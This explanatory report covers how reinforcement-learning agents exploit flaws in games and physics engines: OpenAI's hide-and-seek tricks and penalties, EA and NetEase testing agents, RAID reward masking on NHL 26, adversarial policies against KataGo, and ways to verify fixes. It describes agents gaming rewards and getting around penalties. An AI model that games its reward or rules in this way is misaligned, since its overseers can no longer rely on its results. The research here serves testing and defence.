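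The last trick was endless running. In rare cases, a hider would pick up a box and run away from the play area with it, without stopping. The box blocked the seekers' view, and a hider out of view earns +1 per step at any distance. The program randomised the outer walls, including whether there were any, so some maps may have had nothing to stop a runner.

### What OpenAI changed

Endless running has the best-documented fix. According to the caption, it appeared when there was no explicit negative reward for leaving the play area. In the final game, any agent that goes outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10, which the researchers say is meant to confine agents to "a reasonable space".

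Baker and colleagues don't specify whether an agent is penalized once or at every step it spends outside, but only a per-step penalty would be an effective deterrent. At −10 per step, running away is far worse than standing in plain view, which loses 1 point per step. If the penalty applied only once, a hider that would otherwise be visible for all 144 steps could gain 288 points by running off behind a box, and lose just 10.

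This patch changes the reward. The engine still lets a hider carry a box over the horizon, but a trained hider has no reason to. Some of the behaviour may also have survived inside the square. In two of the three settings with no walls and one agent per team, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields but never built forts. If the −10 rule applied in those runs, which seems likely because the researchers mention no change to it, it limited how far hiders could run but didn't stop them from using boxes as shields.

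A second documented rule comes from a simpler version of the game, called the quadrant environment, which has a single room in one corner, one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. Agents lose reward for leaving the area or taking an object out of it, so removing the ramp is penalized. However, Baker and colleagues don't say that they added the rule to prevent this, and they list no such rule for the main game. Agents in the quadrant environment can't lock ramps, so the hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room with them and block the doors with the boxes. This also keeps the ramp from the seekers, without breaking the rule.

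OpenAI hasn't published what its researchers did, if anything, about ramp launching and ramp removal in the main game. In the reported runs, the hiders settled for locking the ramps at the edge, so something probably kept them from removing the ramps. The researchers might have adjusted the contact settings or added a penalty they didn't mention. Or they may have changed nothing, and the hiders in these runs never discovered the trick. The paper lists agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations" among unwanted behaviours and leaves methods for preventing them to future research.

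The public code doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI has archived the repository and expects no further updates, and the introductory notes explain how to build and run the environments without mentioning exploits or fixes. None of the five open issues concerns the physics tricks. In the newest, from May 2024, a user asks whether anyone can reproduce the hide-and-seek training.

Even the order of events is uncertain, because the captions don't date the behaviours. A trick might have appeared in an early prototype or in a late run. Without a before-and-after comparison, it's impossible to say how much the penalty had to do with endless running disappearing, though a large new penalty would probably eliminate a rare behaviour.

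### A penalty that slowed a trick down

Baker and colleagues did compare different versions of a rule in another game, the food protection game, which they built with the same kinds of agents and boxes. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square in a walled area with no rooms. Two seekers try to eat the pellets, and each pellet they reach gives both of them a reward of +3 and then disappears. Three hiders, whose reward is the negative of the seekers', have seven long boxes to protect the food with.

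An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move in the first 100, and only the seekers in the last 60. The researchers hoped the hiders would build one large fort around as much of the food as possible. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers gave −1 to any hider that came too close to the wall after the preparation phase.

The hiders never built the large fort. During the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders found them. Two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. The third then quickly closed off the corner with a long box, leaving the other two a way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap secure. Baker and colleagues describe the behaviour as completely surprising.

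The gap is in the rules, where "immobile" meant only that the seekers couldn't move themselves, so others could still move them. This isn't an engine error, because a pushed sphere ought to roll or slide.

The researchers then tried the wall penalty in different forms, and the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner every time:

| When hiders paid for being near the wall | Training before the trap appeared | What the hiders did differently |
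|---|---|---|
| Never | About 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | About 70 billion samples | The hiders got out before the trap closed |
| During the whole episode | About 140 billion samples | They stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

The second version, which was the original one, was unlikely to prevent the trap. The hiders did the pushing during the preparation phase, when being near the wall carried no penalty, and only had to leave promptly afterwards. Learning to leave probably accounts for some of the extra training. The third version also penalized them during the pushing. They avoided the penalty by using a box as a pole to reach the wall region without entering it.

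In both versions, the penalty made the trap harder to learn, but it was still possible and well rewarded. The hiders would lose 150 points if the seekers ate all 50 pellets, so even a hider that lost 1 point per step for a few dozen steps near the wall could end up with more points by trapping them.

The researchers designed the penalty to keep hiders near the food and never presented it as a way to stop the trap, so it would be unfair to call it a failed patch. They treated the trap as further evidence that self-play produces complex behaviour. A rule aimed at the trap would have applied to the seekers, for example by anchoring them to the floor during the preparation phase, as a lock anchors a box. The hiders then couldn't have pushed them, whatever the distance to the wall.

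The comparison is still a rare measurement of how a rule that misses the cause of a behaviour affects training. Each extension of the penalty roughly doubled the training needed for the trap to appear. A team that stopped at 100 billion samples would have seen the trap in the first two versions but not in the third, and might have concluded that a penalty throughout the episode had ended it. The doubling is somewhat uncertain because Baker and colleagues don't report how many runs they did for each version, and the time at which a behaviour appears can vary a lot between seeds.

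### The authors' view of the limit

Baker and colleagues describe the main game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and think play is unlikely to go beyond the six stages unless someone extends the environment. This is plausible because once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to move, and the game has no other kind of object. But the researchers had been equally ready to believe that the ramp defence was the last stage, and two more followed.

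Only one of the six stages, box surfing, depends on an engine flaw. Ramp launching, ramp removal and endless running also exploited flaws but happened outside the sequence, so the number of stages doesn't show how many flaws there were. Agents can stop finding new strategies while the engine still contains errors that no strategy in the final runs used.

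## How do game studios use learning agents to find exploits, and what do repeated searches turn up?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found exploits that the researchers weren't looking for, but game studios look for exploits on purpose, because players will find the ones the studio misses. The difficulty is how much there is to check. *Battlefield V*, a shooter from Electronic Arts (EA), has 601 features that need testing. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) estimates that testing them all by hand would take about half a million hours, or roughly 300 years for one person. According to EA's research pages, testers also have to check every earlier version of each feature, including versions that the studio later scraps.

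*Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that NetEase, a Chinese studio that runs online role-playing games, produces three new internal versions of each game a day. The largest game the paper describes, *Justice*, has over 15,000 quests and more than 400 code changes a day. Its 30 professional testers test little beyond the main story, and players find many of the remaining bugs after release.

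Studios already use scripted bots, which follow a programmer's instructions, for part of this work. The bots often steer by a navigation mesh, the developers' map of where characters can walk, so they rarely reach places the developers didn't expect. A learning agent can use the same controls as a player and go anywhere the engine allows, including through a hole in a wall.

### Agents that explore

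EA researchers first used learning agents to look for exploits on small test maps. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Joakim Bergdahl and colleagues let a tester choose a reward that makes the agents either explore a map or try to exploit it. The agents found a wall without a working collision check and areas where a character could get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues don't mention fixing anything or searching again.

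In a follow-up, the team dropped the idea of winning and paid agents only for reaching new places. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a map 500 metres square with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps, and planted some known flaws in it. The program kept a list of places the agents had visited, at least 5 metres apart, and counted the visits to each one. Arriving near place $i$ after $N_i$ visits earned

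$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N_i}{500}\right)$$

Agents earned a reward of about 0.5 for reaching a new place and none for reaching one with 500 visits. Each episode lasted a minute, and the next started from a place the agents had already reached, usually one with few visits, so they could explore further without repeating a long climb. The 320 agents trained one shared policy and reached 90% of the accessible map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random, with the same restarts, reached only the easy areas.

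Whenever an agent crossed a boundary the designers had drawn, the program saved its route. Some routes went through a wall segment whose collision box the team had deliberately removed. Others revealed flaws that nobody had planted, and Gordillo and colleagues report a fix for two of them.

In one case, agents got stuck between two objects, and the engine eventually threw them into the sky and out of the map. The team closed the gap but doesn't report whether later agents found another place where the same thing happened. Closing one gap doesn't change the engine, which would presumably still throw a character wedged somewhere else. The map had at least one more unplanned gap, between two platforms, where agents fell in and got stuck.

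In the other case, agents reached the top of a platform by climbing a corner with slightly sloped walls, although players were supposed to take the elevator. After the team adjusted the slopes, the agents found only the elevator route. Gordillo and colleagues call the elevator "the only option" now, but their tool shows only routes that agents have taken, so it could miss a climb that needs a rare combination of jumps.

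EA later combined the reward for novelty with recordings of expert players, so that agents search thoroughly near the routes people take. EA reports that this gave better coverage and found more bugs than the methods it was compared with. In *Inspector*, Liu, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) trained agents that see only the screen, so that testing needs no access to a game's internal data. In two sample games for the Unreal engine, the agents found a corner where a character could jump and then stand in midair, and a rock that a character could walk inside. The researchers call these potential bugs and don't mention a fix.

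### Agents in a game that keeps changing

Those maps all stayed the same while the agents trained, but a game changes during production. Gillberg and colleagues tried learning agents in two EA games during development. In *Battlefield 2042*, the agents flew helicopters to check that a pilot could reach every intended place without getting stuck. In *Dead Space*, they moved through sections without gravity. Scripted bots did everything else, and the learned policy took over only when a bot climbed into a helicopter or began to float.

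Scripting the helicopters had been hard because the developers kept changing how they flew. Learning helped, but changes to the game still caused problems because a policy fits the version it trained on. Gillberg and colleagues consider it almost certain that a studio will have to retrain as the game changes. They found training directly in the code under development "virtually impossible" and advise starting from a copy of the most stable version. Searching again after each exploit is patched therefore requires a new training run every time, possibly with new settings.

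Speed was another obstacle. The team could run 250 helicopters at once in *Battlefield 2042*, a multiplayer game, but only seven agents in *Dead Space*, which is built for one player. When they tried running the helicopters faster than real time, the physics engine failed and the parked aircraft fell through the ground. A search in an accelerated game could learn to use flaws like this that don't exist at normal speed, so a tester would have to replay anything it found at normal speed before asking a programmer to fix it.

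The account describes getting the system to work and doesn't list the bugs the agents found, so it doesn't cover what happened after a fix.

### NetEase's testers

Researchers at Tianjin University and other universities built Wuji, the best-known system outside EA, with NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) started with 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to derive four oracles, which are rules a program uses to detect bugs. A program couldn't tell from the score alone, for instance, that a game had frozen.

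Wuji combines the two kinds of search. It evolves a population of policies and trains them by reinforcement learning, selecting for winning and for reaching unfamiliar situations. It must select for winning because some bugs appear only after difficult earlier tasks, but a policy selected only for winning gains nothing by leaving its winning route. In two commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs. In their summary, Zheng and colleagues report that the developers confirmed all three, but do not mention whether the bugs were fixed.

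Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Wuji, thought it took too much computation for games that change three times a day, since it trains many policies at once and tests only one version. They trained a single agent to look for differences between versions. The agent plays the new version, and the program then repeats its actions in the old one, step by step, until the two games behave differently. The agent is rewarded for finding these differences, finishing the task and reaching rarely visited states.

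Wu and colleagues tested agents with extra rewards on one task that contained seven bugs introduced by an update. These agents found more of the bugs than agents that played at random or only tried to finish the task. The random agents visited the most states but few of those that differed between versions, because they spent their time in parts of the game unrelated to the task. Wu and colleagues don't describe repairs.

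*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) proposes testers built on language models, which can take on new tasks as soon as an update adds them because they don't need to be retrained.

In *GBGallery*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) restored 76 bugs that NetEase's developers had already fixed in five games, then ran five automated testing methods on those games. The methods found some of the bugs but had trouble with those that depend on unusual combinations of circumstances few players meet. Reaching more game states was a better predictor of finding bugs than running more of the code. That fits with exploits being hard to spot in advance, because a line of code can run thousands of times without the one situation in which it fails ever arising.

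### One forward against the goalie

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, July 2026) describes a long series of searches in a test at EA on a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Developers there keep adjusting the program that controls the goalie, and after each change human testers look for shots that beat it too reliably. The flaws are in the goalie's behaviour, not the physics engine, but the cycle of finding, fixing and searching again is the same.

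The agent controls one forward, who starts near the centre line and faces only the goalie. Fuchs and colleagues wanted exploits that a person could carry out, so the agent uses the buttons and sticks of a game controller. It can act only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements to rule out superhuman movements. It receives the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to the forward, along with its last eight actions.

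The agent gets a reward for each goal it scores and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and taking shots that the game rates as good chances. Without the smaller rewards, an untrained agent that never scores would have nothing to learn from. The learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, also rewards the agent for varying its actions, so it takes longer to settle on a single approach. Training stops when the agent scores in 90% of its attempts or hasn't improved for 50,000 training steps.

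### Twenty runs, two strategies

Fuchs and colleagues first ran this set-up 20 times with different seeds. Each run took 16 to 152 minutes. Nine ended with a snapshot, a quick shot with little backswing, from the left side of the goal. The other 11 ended with a backhand from the right side.

Twenty runs are enough to show that other outcomes were at least uncommon. If each run had a one in ten chance of ending in a third strategy, that strategy would have had an 88% chance of turning up at least once. But later experiments showed that there were many other ways to beat this goalie. Ordinary reinforcement learning misses them because it looks for the best way to score, and an agent that has found a shot with a very high goal rate gets less reward whenever it tries anything else. Changing the seed changes how the agent finds the best shots, but not which shots are best.

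The studio therefore has to find exploits in stages. If it regards the snapshot and the backhand as exploits, its programmers have to improve the goalie against both before another run is likely to show anything new, and then do the same with the next result. Most of the elapsed time goes to this work between searches.

The problem is worse if the snapshot is good hockey that the designers want to keep, because there is nothing to patch and the agent will keep finding it. The studio would then need a reward that distinguishes exploits from proper goals, but Fuchs and colleagues point out that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

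### Paying only for new goals

Their solution, which they call RAID after the initials of the title, is reward masking, meaning that a strategy earns nothing once an earlier agent has found it. Each pass is an iteration, and nobody touches the game between iterations:

1. Train a new agent from scratch until it meets one of the two stopping conditions.
2. Take the best version of that agent and let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the most common type of shot and the average position of the puck at the moment of shooting.
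3. Discard the result if the goal rate is below 10%. Otherwise add the shot type and position to the list.
4. Change the reward so that a goal earns nothing if it uses a listed shot type within 2 metres of the position listed with it.
5. Go back to the beginning with a new agent and a new seed.

Written as a formula, iteration $i$ rewards a strategy $z$ with

$$r_i(z) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}}(z) & \text{if every listed } z' \text{ has another shot type or lies more than 2 m away} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

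where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary reward. A wrist shot from the spot of a listed backhand still pays in full.

Some earlier methods train several agents together and reward them for behaving differently from one another. This can make training unstable because each agent has to differ from others that are still changing. In RAID, the list doesn't change while an agent trains, so each agent faces a fixed reward. However, RAID takes longer because its iterations have to run one after another.

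Fuchs and colleagues also wanted testers without training in machine learning to be able to use the method. A tester can understand a radius in metres, and can widen it to 4 metres to get fewer, more distinct results. Testers can also fill in the list before the first iteration with shots the designers intend or exploits the studio knows about but hasn't been able to fix yet.

### What the iterations found

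The team ran RAID twice on a single PC with a high-end graphics card. One run had 10 iterations and took 14 hours, and the other had 30 and took 48 hours. Within 10 iterations, each run found both strategies from the baseline runs and eight more.

When the team showed the results of its first experiment to the developers of *NHL 26*, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had previously found in sessions lasting hours. The agents could still find them because Fuchs and colleagues had used an outdated version of the game that still contained them. The match is good evidence that the method finds exploits that testers care about, since the agents had no information about the testers' results. It is unclear how complete the method is, because Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the testers had found in total. They also don't report any exploit that the testers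 had missed. They don't reveal which six strategies matched, to avoid helping players cheat.

The rest of the list mixes exploits with good shots that the designers intended, because RAID looks for shots that often go in. A person still has to tell the two apart after the search finishes, but no longer has to wait between runs.

Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the team and exposed a mistake in its program. The researchers had assumed that a player who scores must have taken a shot, so the program at first recorded a strategy only if the agent had shot the puck. Goals without a shot never reached the list of recorded strategies, and later agents could still earn the full reward for them. In the published method, the program uses the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot.

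### Nineteen strategies in thirty iterations

In the longer experiment, the search found fewer strategies as it went on. All of the first 10 iterations passed the 10% threshold, as did 6 of the next 9 but only 3 of the last 11, for a total of 19 strategies. Fuchs and colleagues then stopped the experiment manually because new strategies were taking too long to find.

| Iterations | Passed | Failed |
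|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 to 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 21 to 30 | 3 | 7 |

The table assumes the count starts at 1, as in Fuchs and colleagues' pseudocode for their method. If their list of failures starts at 0 instead, the passes, grouped by tens, are 10, 7 and 2, which is still a decline.

At least eight of the eleven failed iterations were agents that got stuck while a strategy above the threshold was still available. A failed iteration adds nothing to the list, so the next agent gets the same reward with a different seed. The next agent found a strategy that passed after the failures at iterations 11, 15 and 17, after two failures in a row at 20 and 21, and after three at 23 to 25. If the count starts at 1, this happened once more when iteration 30 passed after three failures. Fuchs and colleagues had allowed for agents getting stuck when they decided not to put weak results on the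 list.

The search found new strategies more slowly over time, but it was still finding them near the end. Iterations averaged 1.6 hours, so the first 10 strategies took about 16 hours in total, while the 3 from the last 11 iterations took nearly 6 hours each. Fuchs and colleagues attribute the slowdown to earlier iterations having already found most of the strategies with a high chance of scoring. That is plausible, but the search would also slow down if many strategies remained that were harder for this learning method to find.

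Passing the threshold doesn't necessarily mean much, either. A shot that goes in one time in ten would hardly count as an exploit, and Fuchs and colleagues don't list each strategy's goal rate. If the later strategies only just passed, the real exploits may have run out much earlier than the list suggests.

The shorter experiment is a further check on how complete the list was. Most of its strategies resembled those from the longer one, but they came in a different order, and the eighth iteration of each experiment found a strategy that the other never found. The longer experiment had three times as many iterations and still missed it. (For the same reason, an exploit that fails to reappear after a fix may still be there.)

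### How masking differs from patching

Each addition to the list looks like a patch because it removes the best remaining way to score, so the next agent has to find another. RAID produces in two days a sequence that would take weeks if a programmer fixed the goalie after every iteration. But the goalie stays the same throughout, so the sequence differs from what real rounds of patching would produce.

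A patch can create a new flaw, but masking can't. If programmers taught the goalie to move left earlier to stop the snapshot, it might leave more room on the right, and the next search could find a shot that hadn't worked before. Every strategy on RAID's list was already possible when the experiment began, so the list can show roughly how many weaknesses one version of the goalie had, but not the weaknesses that a series of patches would add.

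The yield also has to fall eventually, whatever the goalie is like. Listed strategies with the same shot type lie more than 2 metres apart, and only so many points with that spacing fit on a rink. For points at least $d$ apart in a convex region with area $A$ and perimeter $P$, the number can't exceed

$$\frac{2A}{\sqrt{3}\,d^2} + \frac{P}{2d} + 1$$

An NHL rink is about 61 metres long and 26 metres wide, which gives a limit of 502 strategies per shot type. If good chances came only from a 10-metre square in front of the net, the limit would be 39, or 13 with a radius of 4 metres. Thirty iterations would not come close to filling the rink, but they could use up a good part of the area near the goal. Some of the decline may therefore come from the geometry of the mask. A patched game has no such limit, because a new version of the goalie can be weak where the old one was strong.

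The mask also misses some places it should cover and covers others it shouldn't. In the shorter experiment, the eighth agent shot from one of two places depending on where it started, and the program recorded the average position. The agent took about a third of its shots from outside the 2-metre circle, so later agents could still earn the full reward for shooting from there. Fuchs and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent switches between two places more than 4 metres apart. The average then lies between them, most shots come from outside the circle, and the next agent can learn the same behaviour again.

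The mask can also hide an exploit that nobody has found yet. In iterations 12 and 13 of the longer experiment, the agent scored from almost the same position but skated in from opposite sides. The search found both exploits only because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. If both had needed a backhand, the mask for the first would have hidden the second, even though the two might have required different repairs. Conversely, two shot types from one position can rely on a single gap in the goalie's coverage. RAID would list them as two strategies, although one change to the goalie would stop both. The number of flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the 19 entries.

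Masking and patching differ most in how they treat legitimate play. RAID masks a good, intended shot just as it masks an exploit, so the next agent has to look elsewhere. A studio that patches would leave the intended shot alone. Once the exploits that score better than that shot are gone, an ordinary search would return it every time, while weaker exploits remained in the game. Suppose the designers are happy with a shot that goes in 80% of the time, and an exploit works 60% of the time. The agent has no reason to use the exploit, so the developers would see nothing to fix in 20 runs. Some players would still find the exploit, because players don't choose shots only for the best goal rate.

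## How can a developer tell whether a fix worked?

Reward masking does not change the goalie. When a programmer eventually does, someone has to check whether the snapshot still works. The developer could rerun the search and see whether it returns the same exploit, or load the old policy into the patched game and see whether it still scores. Fuchs and colleagues considered both tests for *NHL 26* and rejected them.

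### Running the search again

The NERO team tested its fix by evolving its robots again and watching them walk around the walls. But an evolutionary search depends on chance, so it can miss an exploit that is still there.

Nine of the 20 baseline runs in *NHL 26* ended with the snapshot and 11 with the backhand. Suppose a programmer tries to fix the snapshot and the change does nothing at all. A single rerun still ends with the backhand 55% of the time, and the snapshot then seems to be gone. If one run finds an exploit with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

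$$(1-p)^n$$

For five reruns this gives $0.55^5$, or about 5%. Exploits that turn up less often need many more:

| Chance that one run finds the exploit | One rerun misses it | Five reruns all miss it | Reruns needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 5% | 6 |
| 25% | 75% | 24% | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |

At the speed of the baseline runs, 59 reruns would take the team's PC between 16 hours and six days. Nine in 20 is only an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to about 23%. If the true rate were that low, five reruns would all miss the exploit in an untouched snapshot 27% of the time.

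A clean rerun is still some evidence that a fix worked. If the 45% rate is right and a working fix always gives a clean result, a developer who starts out 70% sure of a fix should be about 81% sure after one clean rerun and 98% sure after five.

The weakest assumption is that an unsuccessful fix leaves $p$ unchanged. A patch that only weakens the snapshot can leave the backhand with the higher reward, and the search will then nearly always settle on the backhand, however many times the developer reruns it.

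Reward masking helps with that, but not enough. The longer masked experiment never found one of the strategies from the shorter one. A developer using that two-day search as a retest would have concluded that the strategy was fixed even if nobody had changed the goalie. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that an exploit's absence from a second run doesn't guarantee that it has been fixed.

A more targeted retest would reverse the mask and reward only goals scored with the patched shot type from near the patched position, so no other strategy could hide the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues don't describe this test, and it would work only for exploits that can be defined in the reward. A person would also have to review any goals from that spot, since they might be new, legitimate shots.

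### Replaying the old policy

A developer can test a fix without further training by loading the policy that found the exploit and letting it play the patched game for a few minutes. If it still scores as often as before, the fix has failed.

If the trained policy stops scoring after the patch, the exploit may still work. According to Fuchs and colleagues, a trained policy fits the exact dynamics it learned in, and a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make it fail. For example, if the goalie now starts its move a few frames earlier, the policy faces positions that never came up in training, mistimes its shot and misses, while a player who waited a moment longer would still score.

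Fixes to physics engines can be harder to check, because shortening the time step slightly changes every contact in the simulation, including those unrelated to the exploit. One of Cheney's soft robots would vibrate differently after such a change, even if the floor still gave it free energy.

Recorded inputs are more fragile than a policy because a recording can't react to changes in the game. Liu and colleagues point out that fixed test sequences become obsolete when a game's environment changes, and people then have to write new ones. Gillberg and colleagues make the same point about recorded demonstrations by human players.

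Exact replay is better suited to diagnosis, and Zhou and colleagues used it for that. They judged their fix by counting ejections across all the benchmark's demonstrations. Replaying a single repaired episode would probably not have revealed the one ejection that remained on the can task.

### Having a person repeat the exploit

Fuchs and colleagues rely on playtesters to check a fix by imitating the strategy the agent found beforehand. A person who has watched the video knows roughly why the shot works and can adapt when the goalie moves differently, which a frozen policy can't do.

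Testers still need to count failed attempts, because a few misses in a row can happen by chance. If the exploit still scores one time in ten, a tester has to miss 29 times in a row before the chance of such a streak falls below 5%. This assumes that the tester plays the shot as well as the agent did. A tester who never gets the angle right will report a successful fix even if the exploit still works.

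This answer suits *NHL 26* because Fuchs and colleagues limited their agent to a player's controls and roughly a player's reactions. It wouldn't suit most of the evolution experiments, where only another program can try the exploit again. Nobody could twitch a swimmer's fins by hand as quickly as Sims's creatures did, or steer 30 vibrating soft-robot cells.

### Training the old policy further

The developer can also keep training the old policy in the patched game, rather than freezing it or training a new one from scratch. The old policy starts out near the exploit, so finding it again depends less on luck than it would in a fresh search, and training can correct for small timing changes that would make a replay fail.

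No published study seems to have tested a physics engine patch this way. The nearest case is from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a policy trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The policy won by steering KataGo into cyclic positions, where a group of stones forms a ring that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training.

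As KataGo's training continued, the old adversary won less and less until KataGo was practically immune to it, so replaying the old attack would have made the fix look successful. The researchers then trained the adversary further against a repaired version. After about 1,155 more days of computing on a V100 graphics processor (spread over many machines), it won 47% of 400 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. It won seven of 40 games (17.5%) when KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move.

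The adversary's recovered win rate shows that the repair made the exploit harder to carry out but did not remove it. The extra computing the adversary needed for each percentage point of wins, compared with the unrepaired KataGo, gives a rough measure of how much harder. The researchers think it plausible that with much more training of the same kind, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of computing. That would be useful to a game studio, even though the flaw might still exist.

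Training an old agent further mostly tests for exploits similar to the one it already found. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on later KataGo networks with more than twice as much defensive training. One new adversary beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won by getting KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones, a method unrelated to rings. This method worked less well against deeper search. A studio that had only trained its old agent further might have missed it.

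KataGo's flaw was in a player, so it is a better parallel for the *NHL 26* goalie than for a collision check. KataGo's developers also had no single cause to remove. The steady energy gain in Sims's simulator did have a single cause, the Euler rule, so a fix can remove it completely, and no amount of further training should bring it back.

It can be practical to keep training the same agent after a game changes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a single policy for ten months while the game *Dota 2* and the training program both kept changing. At each major change, the team converted the old neural network into a new one that chose the same actions in the same situations wherever possible, then continued training. It did this more than twenty times, and moved to a new version of the game eight days before beating the world champions.

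After the project ended, the team trained a new policy from scratch in the final version of the game, with about a fifth of the computing that the old one had used. The new policy beat the old, repeatedly converted one in over 98% of games. The old policy had levelled off at a weaker standard of play, and nobody could say exactly why. So if an old policy fails to recover an exploit after a patch, the patch may have worked, or the policy may have got stuck.

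A control would help show whether the patch stopped the exploit or the old policy was only disrupted by a change to the engine. The developer could make a harmless change of similar size elsewhere in the engine and measure how long the old policy takes to recover its exploit. If it takes an hour after the harmless change but still hasn't recovered a day after the patch, the patch itself is the more likely reason. The developer still has to decide how long to run the test. In OpenAI's food protection game, the wall penalty only delayed the trap, so a test that ended too early would have counted the penalty as a successful fix.

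Studios would also have to maintain the training setup. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes retraining after an update as requiring "minimal to no changes to the general setup". Gillberg and colleagues, who tried it on games in production two years later, warn that it can require adjusting the training settings, the rewards and the information the agent receives. They say studios still need, among other things, better transfer of trained models to changed games.

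### Checking the engine without an agent

All of these tests rely on a player to trigger the flaw. A developer who knows what the engine did wrong can check the engine directly, but needs a correct result to compare against, and nobody knows the exact correct path of a tumbling robot. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A common way around it is metamorphic testing, which *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1998 paper by Chen and others. The tester finds a relation between inputs and outputs that any correct program must satisfy, then checks whether the engine satisfies it. A violation means there is a bug.

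*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives an example from databases. Every row in a table satisfies a condition, fails it, or has a blank that leaves the answer undefined. Three queries, one for each possibility, must together return the same rows as a query with no condition. If they don't, the database has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing which rows each query should return.

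A weight on a frictionless spring must not gain energy, so a developer could have tested the repair to Sims's swimmers by simulating such weights at many frequencies for a thousand steps each. With explicit Euler, a step of 0.01 seconds and $\omega = 10$, the energy grows more than 20,000-fold. With half that step, it still grows about 12-fold. Both versions fail the test, and the reordered update passes.

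### PHYFU

*PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) is a more general tool built on the same principle. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs and checks for errors. It tests engines that also calculate gradients, which describe how a small change in the starting state would alter the final state. Robot designers use gradients to improve a controller directly instead of by trial and error.

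The first of PHYFU's two checks rests on a fact about many physical systems: with the same outside forces, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. If the engine brings two clearly different starts to practically the same end, it has made a mistake somewhere. The check for gradients works as follows:

1. Simulate from a starting state $s_0$ and record the final state $f(s_0)$.
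2. Shift the start by a small random amount $\Delta s$ and simulate again.
3. Measure the gap between the two final states, $h(\Delta s) = \lVert f(s_0 + \Delta s) - f(s_0) \rVert$.
4. Use the engine's own gradients to adjust $\Delta s$ so that the gap shrinks, and repeat.

With correct gradients the gap should shrink to nearly zero. If it doesn't, the gradients are wrong.

The starting states have to be physically possible, or the tool could report engine errors that are really caused by impossible inputs. When Xiao and colleagues chose a robot arm's joint angles at random, over 70% of the resulting states were impossible. In some, for example, the palm was inside a hard surface. So they started from a state they had checked by hand, pushed the objects around with random forces and collected the states the engine passed through.

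Xiao and colleagues tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi from Taichi Graphics, and Nimble from Stanford University. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a jumping elastic body. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (about 7%) triggered errors. The team counted 341 of these errors as possible false alarms because they showed no recognisable error pattern.

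One bug can spoil thousands of simulations, so the number of inputs isn't the number of bugs. By publication, the team and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs, and the developers had fixed two. Nimble applied each push twice when several objects collided at once. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, which a user had also noticed after getting poor training results. Brax's developers called this "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". A search could learn to exploit errors like these.

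Xiao and colleagues don't report rerunning PHYFU on the repaired engines, so there is no measurement of how well it verifies a fix. In principle, it should do this better than a replay because it doesn't require the saved inputs to produce a particular outcome. After a patch, the balls may land somewhere new, and the check still passes as long as different starting states lead to different final states.

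PHYFU can't check every fix, though. It relies on the rule that different starting states lead to different end states. Friction breaks this rule, since two blocks that set off at different speeds can slide to a stop on the same spot. PHYFU therefore assumes that there is no friction and that the system isn't chaotic, but walking, climbing and dragging boxes all depend on friction. It would also probably pass the explicit Euler rule that Sims's swimmers exploited, because Euler's errors push states further apart instead of merging them, and the gradients would correctly describe the faulty rule. A tool that checks one law can't confirm a fix for a bug that broke another. No engine check can confirm a fix to the score, such as Krčah's, where the physics was already correct.

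### Keeping the check for later versions

A fix that works today can break in a later release. Programmers call the loss of something that used to work a regression, and they guard against it by rerunning old tests after every change. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a regression made the latest version of Nimble crash every time. This stopped the testing, so they went back to an older version, 0.8.32.

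If a studio treats every earlier output as a fixed target, its tests will count intended changes as regressions, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). For example, if designers make a character jump higher, every recorded jump will differ from the new ones. The survey describes two systems that try to keep tests in line with a changing game. SAGE uses information about each update to choose and maintain tests, and SMART connects changes in the code to the functions that need testing.

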